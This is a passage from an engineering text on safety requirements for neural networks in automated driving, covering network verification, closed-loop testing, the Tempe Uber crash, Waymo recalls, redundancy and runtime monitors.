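*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt by researchers at the German institute fortiss to prove that a driving network meets a requirement. The network suggests how a car should move on a highway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways speed and forward acceleration. The requirement was that the network shall never suggest a large leftward speed when a vehicle is on the left.

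They first checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvres. They then translated the network into linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and used a solver to search for the highest leftward speed the network could suggest when there was a vehicle on the left.

| Network | Highest leftward speed | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
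| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | Not found before the time limit; proved to be at most 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

Clean training data was not enough to ensure that a network met the requirement. The networks were all trained on the same data, but the proof showed, without any test drives, that not all of them met it.

The guarantee for the largest network is weak. In the York example above, the car has 0.95 m on each side in the lane. It would take 2 s to cross that space at 0.47 m/s, but only 0.3 s at 3 m/s, which leaves another component little time to intervene. The limit is also a problem if it applies to the mean of the whole distribution, because a network equally likely to suggest 3 m/s to the left or to the right would have a mean of zero. The limit should apply to the speed the car will actually carry out.

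The proof also assumes the 84 inputs are correct. If the perception system misses the vehicle on the left, the network may steer into it without breaking the proved rule.

### Open-loop and closed-loop measures

Developers often train planners to imitate people, so the obvious test is to compare the planner's trajectory with the one that a human driver took. A common measure is the average distance between the two:

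average displacement = (1/T) · Σ ‖ planned position − human position ‖

The sum runs over T points in time. This measure is open-loop because the planner never controls the car, and its next input comes from the human's recorded drive whatever it suggests. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, and testers count collisions, departures from the road and traffic violations.

The two kinds of measure can disagree in both directions. Suppose the human driver passed a parked lorry with 20 cm to spare. A planner that follows the same path shifted 25 cm towards the lorry has a low average displacement but hits the lorry. A planner that waits behind the lorry may be 30 m from the human's position after a few seconds and still be safe.

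Open-loop tests also miss errors that accumulate. Two planners whose suggested position one second ahead is always 26 cm from the human driver's would get the same score, even if one always errs to the left and the other alternates between left and right. In closed loop, the alternating planner wobbles but stays in its lane. If the other keeps making the same error from each new position, it drifts across the 0.95 m beside the car in less than 4 s. Human recordings contain few examples of a car drifting out of its lane, so a planner trained on them may never have learned to steer back.

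Displacement error is useful for finding mistakes during development, but a safety requirement needs closed-loop measures. It also needs a minimum for progress, because a planner could otherwise avoid most collisions by keeping the car stationary. One possible requirement is that the planner shall complete at least 95% of 10,000 different simulated merges and cause no collisions in any of them. If the merges are independent and representative, zero collisions would give 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 3 in 10,000 merges.

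The accuracy of this number depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. If they only replay a recording, they cannot react, and they will hit a car from behind when it brakes earlier than the original driver did. Reactive traffic helps, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that even a simulator confirmed to predict one planner's accident rate correctly may be wrong about another's. A new planner might, once in 100 million cases, make an odd movement that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator may not contain that reaction, because the old planner never provoked it. A team that retrains its planner should therefore compare the simulator with real drives again, concentrating on manoeuvres that the previous version did not perform.

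### Models without a perception output

An end-to-end model maps sensor data directly to a trajectory. Vision-language-action models, a newer kind, combine camera images with a language model and can describe the scene or give a reason for a manoeuvre in words. Neither kind has to produce a list of detected objects, so many of the requirements discussed so far cannot be applied to them.

| Requirement | What happens without a perception output | Possible replacement |
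|---|---|---|
| Minimum recall for near pedestrians | No detections to count | Minimum share of pedestrians in the car's path for whom it brakes in time |
| Lane position error below 0.66 m | No estimated position | Limit on the car's actual distance from the lane centre |
| Head belongs to a person | No object labels | None on the output; concept analysis may still work |
| Safe following distance | No measured gap while driving | Measure the gap in tests, or with a separate sensor system on the road |
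| Data coverage | Still applies | — |
| Robustness to rain or blur | Still applies, to the trajectory | Limit on how far the trajectory may change |

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, explain that when a modular system has fixed interfaces, engineers can assure each module separately and replace one without assuring the whole system again. Developers give this up with a single network, which has no such interfaces and whose safety is harder to validate and explain. They add that modular systems are losing some of this advantage too, because newer designs let prediction and planning influence each other in a loop. Each module can then stay within its limits while the loop as a whole behaves badly.

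The replacements in the table are requirements on the vehicle's behaviour, which is the level at which Nolte and colleagues would write safety goals anyway. Such goals stay valid for an end-to-end model, but testing behaviour takes a lot of effort. Without components, a team also can't reduce that effort by measuring sensors separately and combining their error rates.

Developers can add a second output that lists the objects the network has detected. This lets them measure recall again, but good recall does not show that the trajectory depends on those detections. A written explanation from a vision-language-action model also does not show what the trajectory depends on. The model might produce the words "slowing for a pedestrian" and a trajectory that does slow down, but because of a zebra crossing rather than the pedestrian. A team can test this by removing the pedestrian from a simulated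 scene and checking whether both the text and the trajectory change.

One can also prove properties of networks that work on images, but the condition is harder to state. The fortiss network had "vehicle on the left" as an input, whereas an image contains only pixels. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), which examined a network from Audi, used a second machine-learning model to describe the condition, so the proof holds only where that model is right about what the image shows.

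*SanDRA* instead checks the decision after the model has made it. Reachability analysis calculates every position that the car and the surrounding vehicles could reach, so software can look for a safe trajectory that carries out the language model's decision. This works for a model of any size because nobody has to analyse its weights. However, the check requires the positions of the other vehicles, so an end-to-end model that uses it also needs a conventional perception system, which must meet all the perception requirements that the end-to-end model seemed to avoid.

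### Excess caution and faulty perception

Critics object that rule-based limits make cars drive too cautiously. The 111 m gap in the worked example is almost twice the 60 m that the two-second rule gives at the same speed. If every car were 5 m long and kept the longer gap, a lane would carry about 930 cars an hour, compared with 1,660 at 60 m. Human drivers would also move into the space. If one cut in 40 m ahead at the same speed, and the planner applied the single-lane response, the car would brake from 108 km/h to about 80 km/h before the gap was safe again, which could endanger the cars behind.

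Hasuo accepts that these responses can be harsh and mentions two remedies. The car can respond more gently before the gap becomes unsafe, or the rule can allow swerving as well as braking, which shortens the distance the car needs. Better parameter values, such as a shorter reaction time, also reduce this distance. A car that reacts in 0.3 s needs only 70 m.

The caution also provides a margin when an assumption fails. Suppose a car keeps a gap of 111 m because it assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but that car brakes at 10 m/s². The proof no longer applies. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the car ahead at about 34 km/h. Braking at 4.4 m/s² would stop it in time, and almost any car can do that on a dry road. The planner should therefore be free to brake harder than the rule requires.

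Hasuo adds that it is hard to prove a learned planner always follows the rules, and that each rule covers only one of a huge number of kinds of scenario. He suggests leaving the planner unproved and adding a simple backup controller that takes over when the planner is about to break a rule. Even an incomplete set of rules then protects the car in the scenarios it covers.

The dependence on perception is harder to address, because no formula can ensure a safe gap to a car that the sensors have missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing systems, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support their target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. But heavy rain can affect both systems at once, as with the camera and radar above.

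For smaller errors, a team can use the rule to work out how accurate perception has to be. If the sensors report 30 m/s for a car travelling at 28 m/s, the calculated distance is 7 m too short. The team can limit the error in the measured speed to 1 m/s and add 4 m to every gap at motorway speed to cover it.

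## Turning known failures into requirements

Engineers can also derive requirements from past failures in their own tests, other companies' cars or similar models. For example, SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake described above, missed a construction worker in about 2,600 test images when its out-of-distribution check was switched on. A team could turn this result into requirements in six steps.

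1. Record the failure. The team stores the sensor data, the software version and the intermediate outputs so that engineers can replay the scene. For SMIRK, the replay would show whether the detector or the check rejected the worker.
2. Find the triggering condition. Engineers change one thing at a time, for example by dressing the businesswoman in the worker's clothes. If SMIRK now misses her too, the clothes are the trigger.
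3. Generalise the condition to a class. Here the class might be people in work clothing that the development data lack, which includes police officers and refuse collectors.
4. Write a requirement on the data, the model or the system. The data could contain at least 30 kinds of work clothing, the model could miss at most 7% of people in each kind, or the car could slow down whenever the check rejects a detected pedestrian.
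5. Add a permanent test. The team runs the original images and new variants on every later version.
6. Check that the fix has not harmed other cases. The check prevents false positives, so a more tolerant one might cause more ghost braking.

A new version of a component can miss fewer pedestrians overall but still miss some that the old version found. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 80. If the new version finds 60 of the 100 that the old one missed, then 40 of its 80 misses are pedestrians the old one found. Engineers should examine those 40 individually, because they may be the closest to the car.

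### Lists of known weaknesses

A team can base requirements on published weaknesses before its own network fails. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists weaknesses of neural networks for perception. Engineers at the same company, Bosch, later expanded the original nine safety concerns to 14. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) defines a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency in a network and sorts the concerns into four groups. The table lists 13 of the 14.

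| Group | Concerns in the group |
|---|---|
| Open world | Limits on how fully anyone can specify the operational design domain; gaps in coverage; change over time |
| Data | Leakage between data sets; poor labels; biases; mismatch between development data and the road |
| Network | Side effects of training choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Mismatch between intended, specified and actual behaviour; performance measures that ignore safety |

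Brittleness means small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output. To turn this into a requirement, a team might start with a pedestrian walking past street lamps at night. The changing light is the triggering condition, which makes the detector miss the pedestrian in some frames. The tracker then confirms the pedestrian too late, so the car brakes too late. A possible requirement is: "For 99% of pedestrians within 50 m, the detector shall not lose the pedestrian for more than three consecutive frames." The team would derive the actual numbers from the tracker and the braking distance.

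The trace matters because the same error can need different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because someone has stuck an adversarial pattern on it, or because the training data contained no sign of that design. Adding images of that design to the training data would solve only the second problem. Abrecht and colleagues also point out that an error is not always hazardous. If the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops.

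A team can set limits on leakage or label errors, but incomprehensibility is harder to turn into a requirement because it affects every large network and no test result will remove it. The list covers only perception networks without a feedback loop, so a team with a learned planner needs to add to it.

### Guide words and failure modes

CV-HAZOP, developed by the Austrian research institute AIT, is a checklist of scenes that are difficult for computer vision. It adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which safety engineers use to search a system for deviations. To form entries, experts divide the system into locations, define parameters for each location, and combine every parameter with a set of guide words (AIT, 2014). For example, the location could be "light source", the parameter "brightness" and the guide word "more". The experts then work out what this combination means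 for a camera, such as a low sun that saturates the image, and what error could follow.

According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts spent a year on the analysis and produced a checklist of more than 900 entries. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) used the checklist to mark difficult scenes in two public data sets. Six algorithms that estimate depth from pairs of images performed clearly worse on those scenes than on average. The follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), confirmed this result with nine algorithms and five data sets. Depth estimation is a different task from detecting pedestrians, so a team would have to check which entries affect its own network.

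Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the component's output instead of the scene. Engineers list the ways each function can fail, then the causes, the effects on the vehicle and the existing safeguards. A pedestrian detector can miss a person, detect one who isn't there, give the wrong position or class, or report too late. For each failure mode, the team can use CV-HAZOP to find causes in the scene and the list of safety concerns to find causes in the network.

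Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) proposed a related framework in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*. Engineers describe an insufficiency of the network, derive a safety mechanism against it, and choose a metric to test whether the mechanism works. The metric is the useful addition, because an FMEA table can list "more training data" as a safeguard without evidence that it helped.

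### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 72 km/h. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, provided the later classifications.

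| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
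| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. That alone might not have been fatal, because the sensors kept detecting her. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

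Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second. From 20 m/s, the car therefore needed about 42 m to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction within 3.5 seconds of detection would have left enough time to stop.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 m left. As designed, it then suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the safety driver time to take over, but it didn't alert the driver until that second was over. Police estimated that the car could brake at 9 m/s² on that road, which would stop it in about 21 m if the brakes acted instantly. Real brakes take time to respond, but braking hard at once would have made the impact much slower than the 63 km/h at which the car hit the woman.

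Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms and the extreme manoeuvres they could cause. The delay reduced one known problem but made another worse, and the sixth step should detect this kind of trade-off.

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The system reported no sensor or system failure, so under the ISO standards, the software's part in the crash was a functional insufficiency.

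| Finding | Possible requirement | Permanent test |
|---|---|---|
| A new class erased the object's history | The tracker shall keep an object's past positions and speed when its class changes | Change the classes in recorded tracks and compare the predicted paths |
| The design did not expect people to cross there | The predictor shall consider a crossing path for any person or unknown object moving towards the car's lane | Simulate crossings along the whole route, at different speeds and angles |
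| The class kept changing | The data shall include people pushing bicycles, prams and trolleys by day and night | Count class changes per person in labelled video |
| The system delayed braking and would not brake hard merely to soften an impact | The system shall brake without delay in an emergency, and as hard as it can if it cannot avoid the collision | Simulate late detections and measure impact speed, along with false braking |

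The tracker requirement is probably the most valuable, because it also protects people whom the network misclassifies for reasons nobody has discovered yet. More pictures of people with bicycles would help only with people who look like those in the pictures.

Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency brake whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

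After the crash, Uber changed the software to retain tracking history and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own claim about the scene that prompted the changes, so it is little evidence of how the software would perform in other scenes.

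### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, traffic must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because some had stopped for a bus and then driven on too early. Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included features to keep the taxi from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified the taxi as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the taxi moved off.

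A requirement to "stop for school buses" would not have covered this failure, because the cars did stop. A better requirement is: "While a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and the law requires traffic to stop, the vehicle shall stop and remain stopped. No prediction about the bus or other traffic shall override this." The permanent test has to cover the whole driving system and run after every change, because a test that ran only when developers changed the school-bus features would have missed a fault that came from the predictor.

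Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It links 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, but knew of no collisions. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that a school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo reassured the district about the updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the update yet.

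The next case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings on a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

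A fix limited to the priority-vehicle features could not prevent this. The requirement above should therefore also cover remote advice, for example by letting the car move only if its own sensors show that the signals are inactive or a second assistant confirms the answer. Without the second assistant, a car that mistakes a parked bus for an active one could wait indefinitely.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had failed. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

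### How widely to draw a requirement

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows how hard it is to choose the right class of failures. The filing for a second recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 events. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better recognition of closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco entered closed lanes by driving between the cones along the edge. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, after another software update.

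More cars then entered closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In a separate case, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing all the traffic on a freeway. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the state's complaint that the new incidents had followed corrective action for those in May. Waymo has reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

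Three versions of a requirement show the choice.

| Width | Requirement | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | The car shall not pass a ramp-closure sign | Does not cover a car that enters between cones |
| Usable | The car shall not enter a lane that signs, cones, barriers or emergency vehicles have closed, unless an authorised person directs it there | The team must list and test many layouts |
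| Too wide | The car shall respond safely to all unusual road conditions | No tester can decide when the test is complete |

A team can check whether a fix covers the whole class of failure by keeping some variants out of development. Suppose it collects 20 layouts of closed lanes and uses 15 to improve the model. If wrong entries fall from 30% to 2% on those 15 but only from 30% to 24% on the other five, most of the improvement is specific to the layouts used in development. The team then needs more varied data, or a planner rule that doesn't depend on recognising the layout.

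Failures that look unrelated can also belong to one class. Waymo's other recall of November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer. In Tempe, reclassifying a pedestrian interrupted the software's track of that person. In both cases, the software seems to have dropped information that was still valid. A team could require the software to retain a known road user or instruction through an interruption of up to, say, five seconds, unless new evidence contradicts it. Testers can check this by hiding people and changing labels in recorded drives.

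### Failures that nobody has seen

Critics object that a list of known failures gives no information about unknown ones, and no list can be proven complete. The CV-HAZOP checklist had more than 900 entries in 2015, and Zendel's 2023 dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, reports more than 1,000. Uber's test fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

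A team can at least estimate how often new kinds of failure still appear. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all recorded failures

If a team has recorded 200 failures and 12 types have occurred only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. If the vehicle fails once every 50,000 km, a new type would appear about every 830,000 km. The team can compare this with the distance the fleet will drive, and continue testing if new types would appear too often.

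The estimate depends on how engineers sort the failures into types. If they split the types more finely, so that 60 occur only once, the chance rises to 30%. They must therefore fix the sorting rules in advance. Failures should also be independent, so the seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May are closer to one observation than to seven. A new release can make the estimate obsolete, as Waymo's change to its predictor did. A low rate of discovery also doesn't show that the remaining failures are mild.

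Field monitoring can reveal failures that no one thought to test. Waymo found its first school-bus event, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring, without a citation. It began to install the fix 44 days later. But monitoring that relies on the car's own perception can miss failures, because a car that does not recognise a stop arm will not report having passed one. A monitoring requirement should therefore also cover reports from police, schools and the public, which may draw on other evidence, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses.

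Engineers can also search for failures in simulation. They might start with the Tempe scene and vary the walking speed, the angle, the lighting and what the person is pushing. A search program then concentrates on the variants in which the car came closest to the person. This finds failures faster than random testing, but the share of scenes that fail does not estimate the failure rate on the road, because the program selects for failures. The program also varies only what someone has modelled, so it could not have found Waymo's school bus fault in a simulator without school buses.

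### Duties to monitor and report

ISO 21448 makes some of this work compulsory for a manufacturer that claims to follow it. As Abrecht and colleagues summarise the standard, clause 11 requires the manufacturer to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires field monitoring to check that assessment and to find new risks as the surroundings change. ISO 26262 also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field and resolve safety anomalies, but it covers only malfunctions, and a team that monitored only for broken parts would have had nothing to record in Tempe.

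National law governs reports to the authorities. In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls vehicles must describe the defect, the risk, the chronology and the remedy to NHTSA. Other companies can learn about failures from these filings, but the filings often lack the detail needed to write a requirement. For example, Waymo attributes the construction-zone events to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, without saying how many events had each cause. Wrong priorities call for a requirement on the planner, while a failure to recognise the zone calls for one on perception and its data.

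A manufacturer can act before it knows how to repair the model. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes a car that detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit and slowed down but did not stop. On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. The monitoring plan should specify who may restrict the operational design domain in this way and what evidence they need before lifting the restriction.

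## Assigning risk to monitors and redundancy, and reviewing the whole set

Some requirements are still impractical to demonstrate after this work. In the pedestrian example above, the camera network may miss at most one pedestrian in 5,000 in heavy rain, because the radar fails to catch half of the camera's misses in those conditions. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would need to test the network on almost 15,000 independent pedestrians in heavy rain without a single miss.

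The team can exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain or assign part of the risk to something other than the network. Suppose it adds an infrared camera that finds 98% of the pedestrians whom both the camera and the radar miss in heavy rain. The chance that no other sensor detects a pedestrian whom the camera misses falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the network's limit returns to one in 100. But the infrared camera now needs its own requirement, and heavy rain may blur its image too.

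### ASIL decomposition

Part 9 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) sets rules for sharing a safety requirement between elements. In ASIL decomposition, engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient for the safety goal on its own, and may develop each to a lower ASIL. If QM counts as 0 and ASILs A to D as 1 to 4, the two new levels must add up to the old one, so ASIL D can become C + A, B + B, or D + QM. Engineers keep the original level in brackets, as in B(D), because some work, such as integration testing, must still follow the original level.

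The two elements must be sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both requirements keep the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. Embitel's *How Important is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262* distinguishes independence from freedom from interference, a weaker condition that only rules out one element's failure causing the other's. Independence also rules out a single cause that disables both. For example, two cameras behind the same windscreen may be free from interference, but they are not independent because dirt on the windscreen can block both.

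Decomposition helps a learned component less than its lower ASIL suggests. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, stresses that the method concerns systematic failures and does not lower the ASIL of hardware for random failures. Changing a network's rating from ASIL D to B(D) also does not reduce the number of pedestrians it misses.

Assigning QM(D) to the network and D(D) to a simple programmed monitor can work with the steering-force limiter described above. It does not work against missed pedestrians, because a monitor that met the safety goal alone would have to find the pedestrians itself, which would make the network unnecessary.

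### When two channels fail together

Suppose two channels each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both channels miss 0.01% of pedestrians. If a share *s* of each channel's misses has a common cause, the joint rate is

P(both miss) = *s* · *p* + ((1 − *s*) · *p*)²

where *p* is the miss rate of each channel. With *s* at one tenth, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.11%, eleven times the independent figure.

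| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |

Adding hardware hardly helps once a common cause dominates. A third channel with the same weakness would lower the 0.108% only to 0.100%. Finding and removing half of the common causes would lower it to about 0.06%.

The way the car combines the channels matters as much as their independence. If it brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, the false alarms of both add up. If it brakes only when both agree, like the emergency brake in the first example, false alarms become rarer but the car misses about 1.9% of pedestrians. Each rule provides redundancy against one hazard, missed pedestrians or false braking, and makes the other worse, so the team has to justify the decomposition separately for each safety goal.

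### Measuring diversity

The most useful measure of diversity is the share of one channel's misses that the other channel also misses, which the team needed for the radar above. If each channel misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and 11 of those misses are shared, the measure is 11%. Independent channels would share about one miss.

To show that the second channel fails on less than 1% of the first one's misses, a team needs 299 such misses without a joint failure, which means testing on about 30,000 pedestrians. Testing the pair directly would take just as many. Recording in glare, fog and darkness produces camera misses faster, but the result holds only for those conditions.

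A team can also compare how the channels were developed. Two networks with different architectures may still share training images, labels and a camera. If the images show no wheelchair users, both networks may miss them. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) lists a diversity measure for redundant models among the fault tolerance requirements but gives no limit. Counting design differences doesn't provide a limit either, so the requirement should limit cases where both channels miss the same object, and the team should use the design comparison to decide which conditions to test.

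Redundancy is already common practice. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, quote an engineer who runs several algorithms and sensors in parallel "to try and get reasonable requirements on every perception component". The requirements on individual components are reasonable only if another requirement covers the components' joint failures.

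### Requirements for four kinds of monitor

A monitor checks for signs that the car should not rely on a component. It needs separate limits on missed alarms, when it fails to flag a dangerous error by the component, and on false alarms. The values below are illustrative.

| Monitor | Example requirement | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection compares the input with the training data | Report snow, floodwater or a blocked lens within 1 s | At most 5% of such events | At most 1 in 10 hours |
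| Uncertainty estimation compares the answers of several networks | Report a missing or misplaced pedestrian in the car's path within 0.3 s | At most 20% of such errors | At most 1 in 10 hours |
| A plausibility check applies rules from domain knowledge | Report within 0.2 s when a tracked pedestrian less than 30 m away vanishes in open view | At most 5% of such events | At most 1 in 50 hours |
| A simpler backup planner replaces unsafe trajectories | Take over within 0.1 s if the learned planner's trajectory breaks the safe-distance rule | At most 0.1% of such trajectories | At most 1 in 1,000 hours |

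The limit on missed alarms depends on how much risk is tolerable for the vehicle. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the vehicle can tolerate 0.1%, the monitor may fail to flag one in ten of those misses, provided the car can still react in time to the rest. False alarms need an hourly limit. At ten images a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm on one image in 1,000 raises 36 an hour.

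The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to an alarm. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three reactions: stopping in a controlled way, switching to a backup, or continuing with reduced performance, for example by slowing down and leaving a larger gap. A needless stop on a motorway could cause a crash, while a needless reduction of 10 km/h mostly annoys people.

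Each monitor or backup misses certain failures. Out-of-distribution detection doesn't catch errors on images that resemble the training data. Several networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer, in which case comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. A plausibility check that flags pedestrians who vanish between frames can't flag one the detector never found. The backup planner usually relies on the same perception as the learned one, so a perception error can affect both.

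*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people from research and from the automotive, telecommunications and related industries. Five had trouble defining what a monitor should measure. Four could see only a model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not reveal more. One engineer warned that a second check lowers the share of true detections, as happened with SMIRK. Another objected to moving all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, saying that safety should come from the combination of the two.

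### A test of the FAME monitor

Yang and Wang tested their monitoring framework, FAME, on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They wrote a rule in a temporal logic for measured signals, and software turned the rule into a monitor. The rule requires any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it stays in that area. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time and under 1 MB of memory.

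In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of the 29, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor detected the failure because the detector had found the same person earlier.

The 29 catches give a rate of 93.5%, but with so few failures the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 99%. For false alarms, Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6% per run. If a run lasted one minute, that limit would allow about two false alarms an hour, far too many if each one triggered an emergency stop. They report false alarms only for the ordinary runs, although a monitor is most likely to raise them in rain and fog.

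The two missed failures are more instructive. The detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover this. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a true pedestrian shall not be labelled "statue". Testers can check this in a simulator, where the true identity of every object is available, but a car on the road lacks that information. A monitor would need an observable sign of the error, such as a "statue" that moves.

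The rule also does not specify a time window. In another run, the confidence dropped for three frames and the monitor raised an alarm, but three frames are more than 10% only if the window is shorter than 30 frames.

Yang and Wang also suggest pairing a network in an ASIL D function with a monitor developed to ASIL B, for example. Under the decomposition rules, the network would still have to reach ASIL B(D). If it can only reach QM, the monitor and the safe reaction must reach ASIL D.

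### Combining the requirements in one argument

A reviewer has to judge whether all these requirements together support the claim that the vehicle is safe. Schwalbe and Schels offer a template in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch contains the argument that the team followed the standard, and the other covers each hazard and every network fault that could lead to it.

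The team must show that each fault is improbable and that the vehicle can handle the faults that remain. The table applies the template to missed pedestrians.

| Claim in the template | Requirement on the emergency brake | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network performs safely on a representative test set | Miss fewer than 1% of pedestrians, on a test set with a minimum number for each condition | Performance and data; past failures add test cases |
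| The network is robust | Stay within stated limits under blur, noise and rain | Performance |
| The network uses correct concepts and relations | Find pedestrians away from zebra crossings; place every detected head inside a detected person | Knowledge |
| The vehicle prevents, detects and mitigates remaining faults | Limit joint misses of camera and radar, and missed alarms of the monitor | Performance and experience |

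None of these claims can replace another. A miss rate of 0.2% is worth little if the test set contains no rain, and a perfect score for heads does not compensate for a failed test in the dark. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) calls for diverse evidence because networks fail in different ways, including instability and incorrect internal logic. But diverse evidence helps only if each piece fills a gap left by the others.

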